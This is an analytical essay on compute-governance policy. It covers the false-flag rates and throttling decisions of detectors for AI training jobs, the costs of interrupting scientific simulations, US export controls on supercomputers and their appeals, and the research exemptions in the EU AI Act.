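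Overlap would matter for chip monitoring too. Rahman and Tajdari start a new 30-second window every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their readings and are not independent. Spacing the windows out would remove the shared readings, but windows from a simulation that keeps one rhythm for ten days would still not be independent. Testing whole jobs avoids the problem but requires a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the wrong-flag rate is below 0.1% per job, a tester would need about 3,000 independent honest jobs with no wrong flags.

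Han and Qu's system responded to each alarm by adjusting the forecasting model. During one episode, the repeated adjustments made the error 12 times as large as it would have been with no monitor. They conclude that these statistical methods lack a response that does only limited harm when the alarm is wrong.

### How sure to be before throttling

An official with a flag in hand can make two mistakes. Call the cost of throttling an honest job C_wrong, and the cost of leaving a reportable run alone C_missed. If the flagged job has probability p of being reportable training, throttling it costs (1 − p) × C_wrong on average, and leaving it alone costs p × C_missed. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose whatever has the lowest expected cost. Here that means throttling only if

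p > C_wrong ÷ (C_wrong + C_missed).

If missing a training run and wrongly interrupting a job are equally bad, the official should throttle only when training is more likely than not. If a missed run is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10%. In the opening example, a flagged job has a 3% chance of being reportable, so throttling on the flag alone makes sense only if a missed run is at least 31 times as bad as a wrong interruption.

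The formula needs a true probability. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a score that only ranks cases by how suspicious they are is not enough. Even a detector's own probability can mislead, because it reflects the examples that the detector learned from. Suppose half of those examples were training jobs, and the detector gives a job a 90% chance of being training. The evidence is then nine times as likely if the job is training as if it is not. Among jobs of which only 1 in 1,000 is reportable, the same evidence implies a probability of 0.9%. An official with a 10% threshold would throttle the job at 90% but not at 0.9%.

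There is usually a third option, which is to investigate further. Suppose that a wrong interruption causes a loss of 100 units and a missed run a loss of 1,000. With p at 3.1%, the average loss is 97 units from throttling and 31 from doing nothing. An investigation that settled the question for less than 31 units would be better than both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends something similar for treaty inspectors. An ambiguous finding could lead to a closer investigation of the site. Inspectors could also demand that clusters shut down, but only in extreme cases, partly because of the economic cost.

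Waiting for an investigation before throttling is also riskier when the machine is larger. At the climate centre, 2,000 H100s would need 146 days to reach the EU's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a day's delay would let a forbidden run complete less than 1% of its training. A frontier developer with 100,000 H100s would reach that figure in about three days, so a day's delay would let it complete about a third. A regulator could therefore reasonably throttle the developer at a lower probability of a forbidden run than it would require for the climate centre.

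### Who sets the two costs

In medicine, the person who would be harmed by a wrong decision can often set the threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy. If he would accept one at a 20% risk of cancer but not below, he treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful to him as an unnecessary biopsy.

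With AI monitoring, a wrongly flagged scientist loses computing time, while a missed training run might endanger the public. The regulator who chooses the threshold would take the blame for a missed run but wouldn't bear the loss of research, and so has a reason to set the threshold low.

A legislature could narrow the gap by making the regulator publish its threshold, which would let anyone calculate how much worse it considers a missed run than a wrong interruption. A regulator that throttles at 5%, for example, is treating a missed run as 19 times as bad, and scientists could dispute that number openly. Or the law could instead require the regulator to pay for computing time it wrongly takes away, so that C_wrong comes out of its own budget. Neither measure would settle how bad a missed run is, because that depends on how dangerous one thinks large models are, and people disagree about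 that by far more than a factor of 19.

### What an interruption costs

C_wrong is easier to estimate. Large simulations save their state to disk every so often, in what is called a checkpoint, and can restart from there after a crash. If a regulator halts a job without notice, the centre loses whatever the job has calculated since the last checkpoint. A halt can come at any point between two checkpoints, so the average loss is half the interval. The job then has to wait for permission to continue, and needs some time to start up again:

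chip-hours lost = chips × (half the checkpoint interval + waiting time + restart time).

If the monsoon simulation saves its state every six hours, a halt loses three hours of work on average. If the regulator then takes a day to lift the halt and restarting takes an hour, the average loss on 512 chips is 512 × (3 + 24 + 1), or 14,336 chip-hours. Only 1,536 of those are work done since the last checkpoint, and a few minutes' warning would save most of them, because the centre could write a fresh checkpoint before the halt.

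If the chips stand idle during the wait, most of the lost chip-hours come from the wait itself, so shortening it helps far more than saving checkpoints more often. If the centre can lend the chips to other users for the day, the machine loses only 2,048 chip-hours, but the researcher still gets her results a day late.

Throttling all 512 chips to half speed for a day would lose 6,144 chip-hours but destroy no finished work. Throttling only some of the chips may still slow the whole simulation, because the calculation for each patch of atmosphere needs data from neighbouring patches. Running eight chips at half speed could slow all 512 to close to half speed.

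### Four protections in the same example

All four protections can now go into the example of 100,000 jobs. The comparison needs several more assumptions, which a reader can replace:

- Each wrongly halted job uses 16 chips and has the same delays as the monsoon simulation, so it loses 16 × 28 = 448 chip-hours.
- The owner of every halted job appeals, and honest jobs restart after a day.
- Staff spend two hours on each review and each appeal.
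- Exempt sites run a quarter of all jobs, including a quarter of the reportable ones.
- The allowlist covers 60% of honest jobs, and nobody hides training under a listed name.
- Reviewers clear 95% of wrong flags and mistakenly clear 5% of right ones.

| Protection, with appeals in every case | Honest jobs halted | Chip-hours lost | Staff hours | Reportable runs halted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
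| Appeals only | 3,057 | 1.37 million | 6,300 | 99 |
| Exemption | 2,293 | 1.03 million | 4,700 | 74 |
| Allowlist | 1,223 | 548,000 | 2,600 | 99 |
| Review before halting | 153 | 68,000 | 6,800 | 94 |
| Allowlist and review | 61 | 27,000 | 3,000 | 94 |

When appeals are the only protection, the lost computing equals about four weeks of running the climate centre's entire 2,000-chip machine. An allowlist and review together reduce that to about 14 hours.

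Review before halting takes only slightly more staff time than appeals alone. If almost every honest user appeals, staff have to examine each case anyway, and doing so before the halt prevents 95% of the lost computing. Appeals alone would save more staff time if many users didn't appeal, but those users' jobs would stay halted.

Review also lets an official be more certain that a flagged job is reportable. Of the 247 jobs that reviewers decline to clear, 94 are reportable, which raises p from 3% to 38%. Halting a job then makes sense if missing a reportable run is at least 1.6 times as bad as a wrong interruption, down from 31 times before review.

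The allowlist's effect depends on which programs are on it. The table assumes that listed programs attract wrong flags at the same rate as other programs. If the list held mostly old 64-bit codes that no detector would flag as training, it could cover 60% of honest jobs and remove hardly any wrong flags. Wrong flags may instead cluster on a few programs, in which case a short list of those programs might remove most of the flags.

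Of the protections here, only the exemption removes both kinds of flag in the same proportion. It leaves the flags at other sites no more reliable than before, and 25 reportable runs go unmonitored. That number would be smaller if almost no reportable training took place at exempt sites, so the result depends on how much training such a site could do.

The staff figures depend heavily on how long each review takes. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, uses a rate of 12 alerts an hour for security analysts. At that rate, one person could review all 3,156 flags in about 263 hours, or less than seven working weeks. The table allows two hours a flag, which seems more realistic if the reviewer has to telephone a centre and read its job records. At that pace, the work needs about four full-time staff.

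The workload depends even more on what counts as one flag. At 3.06% per non-overlapping 30-second window, the monsoon job alone would get about 88 wrong flags a day. An analyst handling 12 an hour would spend more than seven hours a day on this one legitimate simulation. Erbacher describes a more extreme case in network security, where a detector checks each packet separately and wrongly flags 0.37% of them. He calculates that 2.5 terabytes of incoming data a day would require nearly 37,000 analysts per shift. A regulator therefore has to group a job's flags into a single case before anyone reviews them.

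Finally, somebody has to decide what happens to a job that no reviewer has reached. If the rule is to halt it and the regulator employs only half the reviewers it needs, about 1,600 legitimate jobs would stop in a year instead of 153.

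## How US export controls treat supercomputers and trusted sites

US law already restricts some large scientific computers without measuring what they compute. Since October 2022, suppliers have needed a government licence to send many kinds of chips and computers to a supercomputer in China. Suppliers apply the rule by checking the machine's specifications and location, so it doesn't depend on a detector that could misclassify a simulation. Scientists doing harmless work can still lose access to equipment. The licences, trusted-site schemes and appeals open to them are the nearest existing models for protecting scientific users from a rule about AI chips.

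The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls. Its Export Administration Regulations apply to goods that leave the United States, goods that pass from one foreign country to another, and many foreign products made with US technology. The regulations do not restrict a computer in Colorado because of the calculations its owner runs.

### The supercomputer rule, test by test

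The rule is part of section 744.23 of the regulations, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. A supplier needs a licence when all of the following are true:

- The machine meets BIS's definition of a supercomputer.
- It is in Macau or Country Group D:5, or is going there. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.
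- The supplier is sending a chip or computer in one of the listed export categories, which include fairly ordinary processors and servers.
- The goods will help somebody develop, build, install, run, maintain or repair the supercomputer, or will go into a component for it.
- The supplier has "knowledge" of this when the goods leave.

BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with a maximum theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. A note to the definition gives the example of racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. The limit is equal to 400 of these racks standing side by side on 6,400 square feet of floor. The space can include aisles and adjacent floors, so splitting a machine between floors does not take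 it outside the definition if it all still fits.

The regulations define knowledge of a fact to include both being sure of it and being aware that it is very probable. BIS can infer that awareness if a supplier ignored what it knew or deliberately avoided finding out, so declining to ask the customer is not a defence. BIS can also tell a supplier that a particular shipment needs a licence. If an official does so by telephone, written notice must follow within two working days.

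The rule in BIS (2022) originally covered only supercomputers in China. BIS then added Macau, and BIS (2023) extended the rule to all of Group D:5 from 17 November 2023. The 2024 amendments mattered less for supercomputers. BIS (2024) corrected drafting errors in April, and BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), published in December, mainly covered chip manufacturing and goods made abroad.

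None of these amendments raised the capacity thresholds, although computers have become much faster. When BIS chose 100 petaflops, fewer than a dozen machines on the public Top500 ranking had a theoretical peak that high. A fixed threshold like this covers a few national facilities at first and gradually comes to cover large universities too.

### A university cluster against the definition

Suppose a university owns 2,000 H100s, the same number as the imaginary climate centre. NVIDIA's published ratings for the chip give these totals:

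| Arithmetic | One H100, teraflops | 2,000 H100s, petaflops | Limit, petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, general circuits | 34 | 68 | 100 |
| 64-bit, matrix circuits | 67 | 134 | 100 |
| 32-bit, general circuits | 67 | 134 | 200 |
| 16-bit, matrix circuits | 989 | 1,978 | None |

One of the two 64-bit totals is above the limit and the other is below it. They differ because an H100 has general circuits for any 64-bit calculation and faster ones that only multiply matrices. The definition refers to maximum theoretical capacity, so the higher total probably applies, which would make this cluster a supercomputer. On that reading, the cluster would qualify even if it ran only a climate code that rarely multiplies matrices and might never reach even 68 petaflops. Any other compact cluster with about 1,500 H100s or more would also qualify.

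The cluster easily passes the size test. With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, it needs 63 racks. At 104 cubic feet each, the racks take up about 6,550 cubic feet, excluding aisles, which is less than a sixth of the limit.

The 16-bit total is by far the largest, but it doesn't affect the result because BIS's definition counts only the kinds of arithmetic that traditional simulations need, not the kind that most AI training uses. An AI developer could build a machine better at training than the university's and stay below the limits by choosing chips with weak 64-bit arithmetic, although separate rules on advanced chips would still apply.

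The university's cluster is a supercomputer wherever it is, but the rule applies if it is in Shanghai and not if it is in Hamburg. In Shanghai, a supplier who knows about the cluster needs a licence to send it a listed server or a replacement processor. The requirement is the same whatever the size of the jobs, so it can affect a student's 64-chip simulation, which depends on the same spare parts as a run that fills the whole machine.

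### The weather centre and the weapons laboratory

The definition of a supercomputer does not depend on what the machine calculates, so a weather centre and a nuclear weapons laboratory in China face the same licence requirement if their machines are large enough. BIS notes that supercomputers are used for "computationally intensive tasks including scientific and engineering work", but Section 744.23 has no exclusion for research, teaching or public forecasting. Its exclusions concern chip manufacturing, such as one for assembling and packaging finished chips.

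In 2022, BIS justified its supercomputer controls by saying that China was using supercomputers to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to analyse battlefield effects. In defending a related control on chip-making, BIS said that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the military, makes it harder to tell which goods are for forbidden purposes. This argument applies at least as well to supercomputers, because the same machine can model weather or nuclear warheads depending on the program it runs.

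Before 2022, BIS restricted particular users through its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that suppliers may not serve without a licence. In 2015 it listed four Chinese organisations involved with supercomputers believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities. It listed five more in 2019 for work on very large computers with military ties, and seven in 2021 for supporting China's military or its weapons programmes. Each listing required some evidence about the organisation, a step the 2022 rule removed for every machine above the threshold.

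Covering every large machine makes evasion harder, because a military user can't avoid the controls by working through an unlisted civilian centre. It also lets BIS restrict exports to a weather centre without showing that the centre did anything wrong. That may be reasonable where US inspectors have little chance of seeing what a machine does, but the case for a similar rule is weaker in a country where the regulator can visit the centre and read its job records.

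The rule can also affect machines below its threshold. One commenter told BIS that the 2022 controls were so complex that cautious companies would "over-comply" and stop legitimate trade. BIS disagreed that only a few experts could understand the controls, but it simplified some calculations and published five new warning signs for exporters. A Chinese university's 60-petaflop cluster is outside the supercomputer definition, but a supplier who is unsure how to count petaflops might still refuse to sell the university a server.

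### Asking for a licence

A foreign scientist who needs a licence usually cannot apply for one alone. According to BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, only a person in the United States can apply to export goods from the country. The foreign buyer can authorise a US agent to apply, but otherwise depends on the supplier being willing to do so. If the goods are already abroad, the foreign party can apply directly.

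BIS reviews applications for organisations headquartered in Macau or Group D:5, which includes China, with a "presumption of denial", meaning that it expects to refuse them. It presumes approval if the buyer is headquartered in the United States or a listed friendly country and no organisation from Macau or Group D:5 owns most of it. A German carmaker that runs crash simulations on a supercomputer in Shanghai could therefore expect to get parts that BIS would probably refuse to a Chinese university in the same city.

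The university's one promising argument would be to show that a foreign product does the same job and needs no licence under this section, because BIS would then consider its application case by case. BIS also weighs the level of the technology, the customers, the plans for complying with the rules, and any contract already signed. The university could point to its civilian research as a customer, but BIS need not give that research much weight. In the 1980s and 1990s the US government let some foreign civilian centres buy supercomputers under special safeguards, but section 744.23 includes no standing arrangement of that kind.

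In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy for some AI chips going to China and Macau. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips no more capable than about the level of an H200. Among other things, the exporter has to certify that:

- US customers will not face delays because of the sale;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers;
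- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use;
- an independent US laboratory has tested the chips' performance.

The applicant also has to name remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran and five other places. These conditions control who uses the chips and how powerful the chips are, but not whether a user is training an AI model or simulating a monsoon.

Read literally, the regulations after the January change could give a university case-by-case review for the H200s in its supercomputer but a presumption of denial for other processors in the same machine. The supercomputer paragraph lists many of the ordinary processors and servers that surround chips like the H200. It does not list the H200's own export category, because those chips already need a licence under another section. The exporter must also certify that no end-use rule forbids the sale, which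 might block the H200s too. A regulator writing a rule for AI chips could avoid this problem by approving a whole facility or job at once.

BIS expected the January change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. A count of refused applications therefore understates the effect of a presumption of denial, because many suppliers never apply and the scientists they would have supplied do not appear in the figures.

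Licence exceptions let suppliers ship without an individual licence if they meet set conditions, but BIS allows none to override the supercomputer rule. In October 2023, BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing for certain advanced chips. An exporter sending eligible chips to China has to notify BIS 25 days in advance and wait for an answer, so the exception works much like a fast licence.

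An exporter who is unsure about a sale can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The exporter must describe the buyer, the goods and their purpose, and BIS replies on whether a licence is needed or likely to be granted. The reply does not bind BIS to issue a licence later. A computing centre that got a similarly non-binding answer about a planned simulation would have some reassurance, but could not safely commit a month of machine time based on it.

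### Validated end users

The validated end-user programme gives trusted sites a standing authorisation. The government investigates a buyer once, and suppliers can then send that buyer approved kinds of goods without applying for a licence each time. BIS started the programme in 2007 for buyers in China and later extended it to India. In October 2024 BIS created a separate version for data centres outside the arms-embargoed countries, which include China, so the university in Shanghai could not use that version.

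Section 748.15 of the regulations and its supplements set out what a data centre must do in return. The applicant discloses its ownership, its current and likely customers, and its physical and computer security, and explains how it will keep chips and computing time away from people who are not allowed to have them. It must also accept visits from US officials, keep records, and report regularly on the equipment it has received and how that equipment is being used. A committee of officials from several departments must agree unanimously before a site can join.

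This protects a site from delay but subjects it to more supervision. A national weather service with a few hundred known users could probably meet the conditions without much trouble. A university centre that gives computing time to visiting researchers and international projects would find them harder to meet, because it often cannot name next year's users. However, none of the conditions requires a detector, and the inspectors can ask what a machine is for.

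A site can lose its trusted status because it breaks the conditions or because US policy changes. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke an authorisation, and the committee needs only a majority vote to remove a site. BIS announced several removals alongside its December 2024 rules. In August 2025 it said it would revoke the authorisations of chip plants in China owned by Samsung and SK Hynix, with 120 days' notice. It described the programme as a loophole it wanted to close, and did not accuse the plants of diverting equipment. Trusted status is still useful to a supercomputing centre, but a centre that plans purchases five years ahead cannot count on a status that can end in four months.

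### The exemption that BIS asked engineers to design

In the October 2023 rule, BIS considered exempting chips from its controls on advanced chips if their design reliably prevented them from being combined in large numbers to train powerful AI models that could also have dangerous uses. It asked the public for technical ways to do this and took comments until 18 December 2023.

The idea of limiting how many chips can work together was attractive because it targeted large-scale training directly. A laboratory that needed only 16 chips could buy ones that cannot join a larger cluster, and nobody would need to know what it computed. But the limit would also restrict large simulations, because they too need many chips working together. The monsoon simulation, for example, needs 512 chips exchanging data throughout the run. To exempt such simulations, designers would have to distinguish their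 traffic from training traffic, which would bring back the risk of wrong flags.

BIS has not turned the request into an exemption. Its later rules still sort chips by performance, memory bandwidth, destination and customer. The January 2026 policy comes closest to a technical test by having an independent laboratory check whether a chip is as fast as the exporter claims, but the laboratory does not look for a built-in limit on what the chip can do. Proposals from outside government to exempt small AI clusters have since developed the idea further.

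### The AI Diffusion Rule and what replaced it

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips going almost anywhere. It also introduced the first US export controls on AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

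The rule would have made it easier for many scientific users to buy computing power. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes an exception for low processing performance, which allowed limited amounts of computing power to be exported without a licence to any country except the arms-embargoed ones. Each recipient could receive up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance a year, or about 1,700 H100s. A university in São Paulo could have bought most of the imaginary climate centre's machine in one year without having to explain its research.

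The rule also split the trusted data-centre programme in two. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could apply for "universal" status, which would let them build data centres around the world under one authorisation. Companies from other countries outside the embargoed group could apply for "national" status, which was limited to specified locations.

None of this took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would rescind and replace the rule, and BIS said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it.

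Part of the confusion concerned an older requirement that the Diffusion Rule had moved to another section. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that suppliers have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered organisation, even at a site outside China. Companies were unsure whether the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also covered this requirement. On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the promise, BIS told them that it did not. The same guidance let legitimate data-centre operators keep using and servicing their chips until further notice.

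BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists three new licence exceptions among the rule's additions. Morrison Foerster report only one of these as surviving, the exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips, and do not list the exception for small purchases among the parts kept. The trusted data-centre programme began three months before the Diffusion Rule, so it should continue in its original form, without the split into universal and national status.

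The November rule restored the earlier licence requirements for advanced chips going to countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. The university in São Paulo can now get its H100s only under a licence, while a US-headquartered company building a data centre next door can get them without one if its supplier reports the sale. BIS's summary mentions no change to the supercomputer definition or its capacity figures.

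The November rule also closed a route that scientists could use to reach restricted chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese institute could therefore rent time on chips abroad that suppliers could not have shipped to it. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will exceed the rule's threshold of 12 million units for such customers.

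Suppose the imaginary climate centre is in Hamburg and lets a Chinese institute run the monsoon simulation there. The job's 512 chips amount to about 8.1 million units, which is below the limit. A second simulation of the same size for another Chinese institute would bring the total to 16.2 million. The limit applies to the aggregate, including computing power at linked data centres, so the centre would probably need a licence even though each job alone is below the limit. Some of BIS's summary refers to "companies", but the description of the new control uses the broader word "entity", which could include a university.

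The rule does exclude a type of computation: commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop or posts on a social network. BIS says these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". One could equally argue this about rainfall forecasts, but the summary lists no similar exclusion for scientific work. Computing centres can request one in public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

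The recommender exclusion shows that a US regulator is willing to exempt a type of computation by name. A data centre still needs some way to know that a customer claiming the exclusion is not training a language model. BIS requires data centres to investigate their customers, which works best when the customer is a well-known retailer with an obvious use for recommendation software. A national weather service would be in a similar position, but a small research group with a new type of model would find it harder to prove what it was doing.

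Data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they do not, they can end the service or risk future restrictions on their exports. This grace period is better for researchers than an immediate cut-off, but it may be too short for a project that booked computing time for the whole of 2027.

### Contesting a decision

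The way to contest a decision depends on its type:

| Decision | Remedy | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned refusal of a licence | Written reply | BIS, with other departments | Reply within 20 days |
| Final refusal of a licence | Appeal under 15 CFR part 756 | Under Secretary who heads BIS | Appeal within 45 days |
| Entry on the Entity List | Request for removal or change | Committee of several departments | Request at any time |

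The departments must settle an ordinary licence application or refer it to the President within 90 days, not counting certain delays, such as time BIS spends waiting for information from the applicant. If BIS intends to refuse, it explains why and gives the applicant 20 days to respond, so some errors can be corrected before the refusal takes effect.

Part 756 lets anyone directly and adversely affected by a BIS decision appeal to the Under Secretary. The appeal must arrive within 45 days of the date on the written notice. The Under Secretary may hold an informal hearing and can give the case to another official. The regulations require a decision within a "reasonable time" but don't set a number of days. That decision is final.

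An appeal goes to the Under Secretary who heads BIS, the agency that refused the licence. A new official may well notice a factual mistake, such as a miscount of a cluster's petaflops, but has less reason to question the agency's policy. The decision stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary grants a stay. A centre that BIS has refused new chips can keep using its old ones while it waits. If a regulator had halted one of the centre's simulations, the same procedure would, without a stay, keep the job stopped until the appeal was decided.

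A university cannot use the part 756 appeals procedure to argue that 100 petaflops is the wrong threshold, because the procedure does not cover challenges to the regulations themselves. The university would have to petition BIS for an amendment or respond when the agency asks for comments. Part 756 also does not cover a refusal to remove an organisation from the Entity List.

An organisation that wants to get off the Entity List writes to the End-User Review Committee, which has members from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. The committee should vote within 30 days after its chair circulates a proposal, unless its members unanimously agree to postpone. It can add an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. A department that disagrees with the result can take the case to more senior officials, but the listed organisation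 cannot.

These voting rules make it easier to list an organisation by mistake than to remove it. If three of the four core departments are convinced that a supercomputing centre does only civilian work, the fourth can still keep it on the list. The four organisations that BIS listed in 2015 over nuclear-related supercomputing were all still there in October 2022. They may never have asked to be removed, or may have deserved to stay, so their case does not show how the committee treats a well-founded request.

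Reliable success rates for licence applications are hard to find. In comments on the 2022 rule, one commenter asked BIS to make any licensing statistics it released as complete as possible, including applications that were pending, facing refusal, returned without a decision, or approved with conditions. BIS replied that the law generally requires it to keep certain information confidential unless release is in the national interest. Protecting business secrets is a fair reason to withhold individual applications, but a weaker one to withhold totals, which would let a computing centre see how often applicants like it succeed and how long they wait.

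Going to court is rarely a practical alternative. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most BIS decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies. A US company can still bring a constitutional claim, but a foreign university denied a server would have few legal grounds for a challenge.

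## How the EU AI Act excludes scientific research

The US supercomputer rule has no exception for science, but the 2024 EU AI Act excludes much scientific work. The Act regulates AI mainly when somebody supplies it to others or starts using it. Its heaviest duties fall on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps a doctor make a diagnosis. The Act is relevant to wrong flags because lawmakers had to decide what counts as scientific research, which lawyers have since found difficult.

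### Two exclusions with different tests

Article 2(6) excludes AI that somebody specifically develops and puts into service for one purpose only, "scientific research and development", along with its output. Article 2(8) excludes the work of researching, testing and developing AI until somebody places the result on the market or puts it into service. In *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026) call Article 2(6) the scientific-use exemption and Article 2(8) the development-phase exemption.

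| | Article 2(6), scientific use | Article 2(8), development |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Finished AI | Work on unfinished AI |
| Purpose required | Scientific research only | Any, including a commercial product |
| When it stops applying | When the AI serves another purpose | When the AI goes on the market or into service |

Placing AI on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose. A laboratory can therefore put its own system into service without sharing it with anyone else. Article 2(8) then stops applying, and the laboratory has to rely on Article 2(6).

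Recital 25 (full text in the AI Act Explorer) is not binding but helps interpret the Act. It confirms that product-oriented research is also exempt until the product goes on the market or into service. Any other AI system that may be used for research remains covered, so a chatbot is not exempt just because a chemist uses it to plan experiments.

Recital 109 exempts people who develop or use general-purpose models for scientific research from the duties on those models, whereas Article 2(6) requires both development and use to be scientific. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes this mismatch and argues that the article must prevail because a recital cannot override the law it explains.

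### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but neither research exclusion changed. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) have the same wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes, as in the 2024 text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. The amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and was due to enter into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

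The amendments changed the rules for testing in real-world conditions, such as trying out an unfinished diagnostic system on a hospital ward, which the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets developers of more kinds of high-risk AI carry out such tests under a separate procedure. The developer submits a plan to the national authority, and the plan counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days, unless national law rules out approval by silence. A similar rule would help a computing centre waiting for clearance to run a simulation, because an understaffed regulator could not hold up the job by failing to reply.

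Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) reported in January that researchers were asking the European Commission to explain the exclusions in more detail, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products. No such guidance appears to have come out by early December.

### Four cases

The monsoon simulation at the imaginary climate centre needs neither exclusion, because it isn't AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. A traditional simulation also makes predictions, but by solving equations that people wrote.

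Even the centre's small rainfall network may fall outside the Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude machine learning that only speeds up an established physics simulation, such as by approximating cloud processes. The guidelines are not binding, but a regulator would have trouble justifying a decision to ignore them.

Suppose a university laboratory trains a model to predict which mutations make a protein more stable, and uses it only in its own experiments. Article 2(8) exempts the training, and Article 2(6) exempts the later use. Meszaros and colleagues give a very similar example, a university system that analyses cancer images in a laboratory and plays no part in diagnosis, and classify it as exempt.

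The exclusion is less certain to apply if the laboratory changes the system's purpose. Meszaros and colleagues describe developers who set out to detect melanoma in patients and later decide to use their system only for research. Read literally, Article 2(6) does not cover their system, because they did not begin with a purely scientific purpose. Meszaros and colleagues call that result illogical and list the case as unclear.

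#### The same model, released openly

Scholars disagree about whether the protein model stays exempt if the laboratory posts it online for anyone to download. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that Article 2(6) protects only putting AI into service, whereas publishing it counts as placing it on the market. On this reading, publication would also end the protection of Article 2(8). Meszaros and colleagues instead treat AI placed on the market solely for research as exempt.

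The wording supports Wernick and Meding, since Article 2(6) doesn't mention the market. But their argument also requires a university's free download to be a commercial activity, which is harder to show. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, commercial activity takes place in a business-related context and is judged case by case. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists don't count.

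Wernick and Meding reply that many high-risk systems belong to public bodies, so a definition that excluded non-commercial suppliers would defeat the Act's purpose. They conclude that "commercial" includes professional activity in general. This seems broader than necessary. A public authority that builds and uses its own system has put it into service, and the Act's definition of "putting into service" doesn't mention commerce. So the Act would still cover that authority even if a university's free download were not commercial.

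Losing the exclusion might also make little difference to this laboratory. Its model is not general-purpose, and predicting protein stability is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act also exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules. The laboratory would face more legal risk if it released a complete diagnostic tool. For such cases, Wernick and Meding suggest publishing only the model's weights, which are arguably not a "system", or stating that the release is for scientific research. They warn that nobody knows how much protection such a statement would give.

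#### A model built with a company

Suppose instead that the laboratory builds the protein model with a company that hopes to sell improved enzymes. Article 2(8) covers both partners while they develop the model, regardless of their commercial aims. Once the company uses the finished model to design products, it can no longer rely on Article 2(6). The university's position is unclear even if it uses its own copy only for science, because the partners developed the model for both scientific and commercial purposes. Meszaros and colleagues are firmer about a university that buys a company's diagnostic system and uses it only for research. They think the system is not exempt, because the company did not develop it solely for science.

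The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looks for a definition in EU chemicals law, which separates scientific research from product-oriented research by scale and purpose. That law defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate fault to study the fault would be scientific research, while finding ways to use a company's GPUs more efficiently would be product-oriented research.

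Pistillo himself doubts that scale is a good test, since the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and plainly scientific. Similarly, in supercomputing, a size limit would deny the research exemption to a climate centre's largest runs, however scientific they were. EU data protection law defines scientific research more broadly, including applied and privately funded work, so the same partnership's work could count as scientific research under that law and as product development under the AI Act.

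### The argument over "sole purpose"

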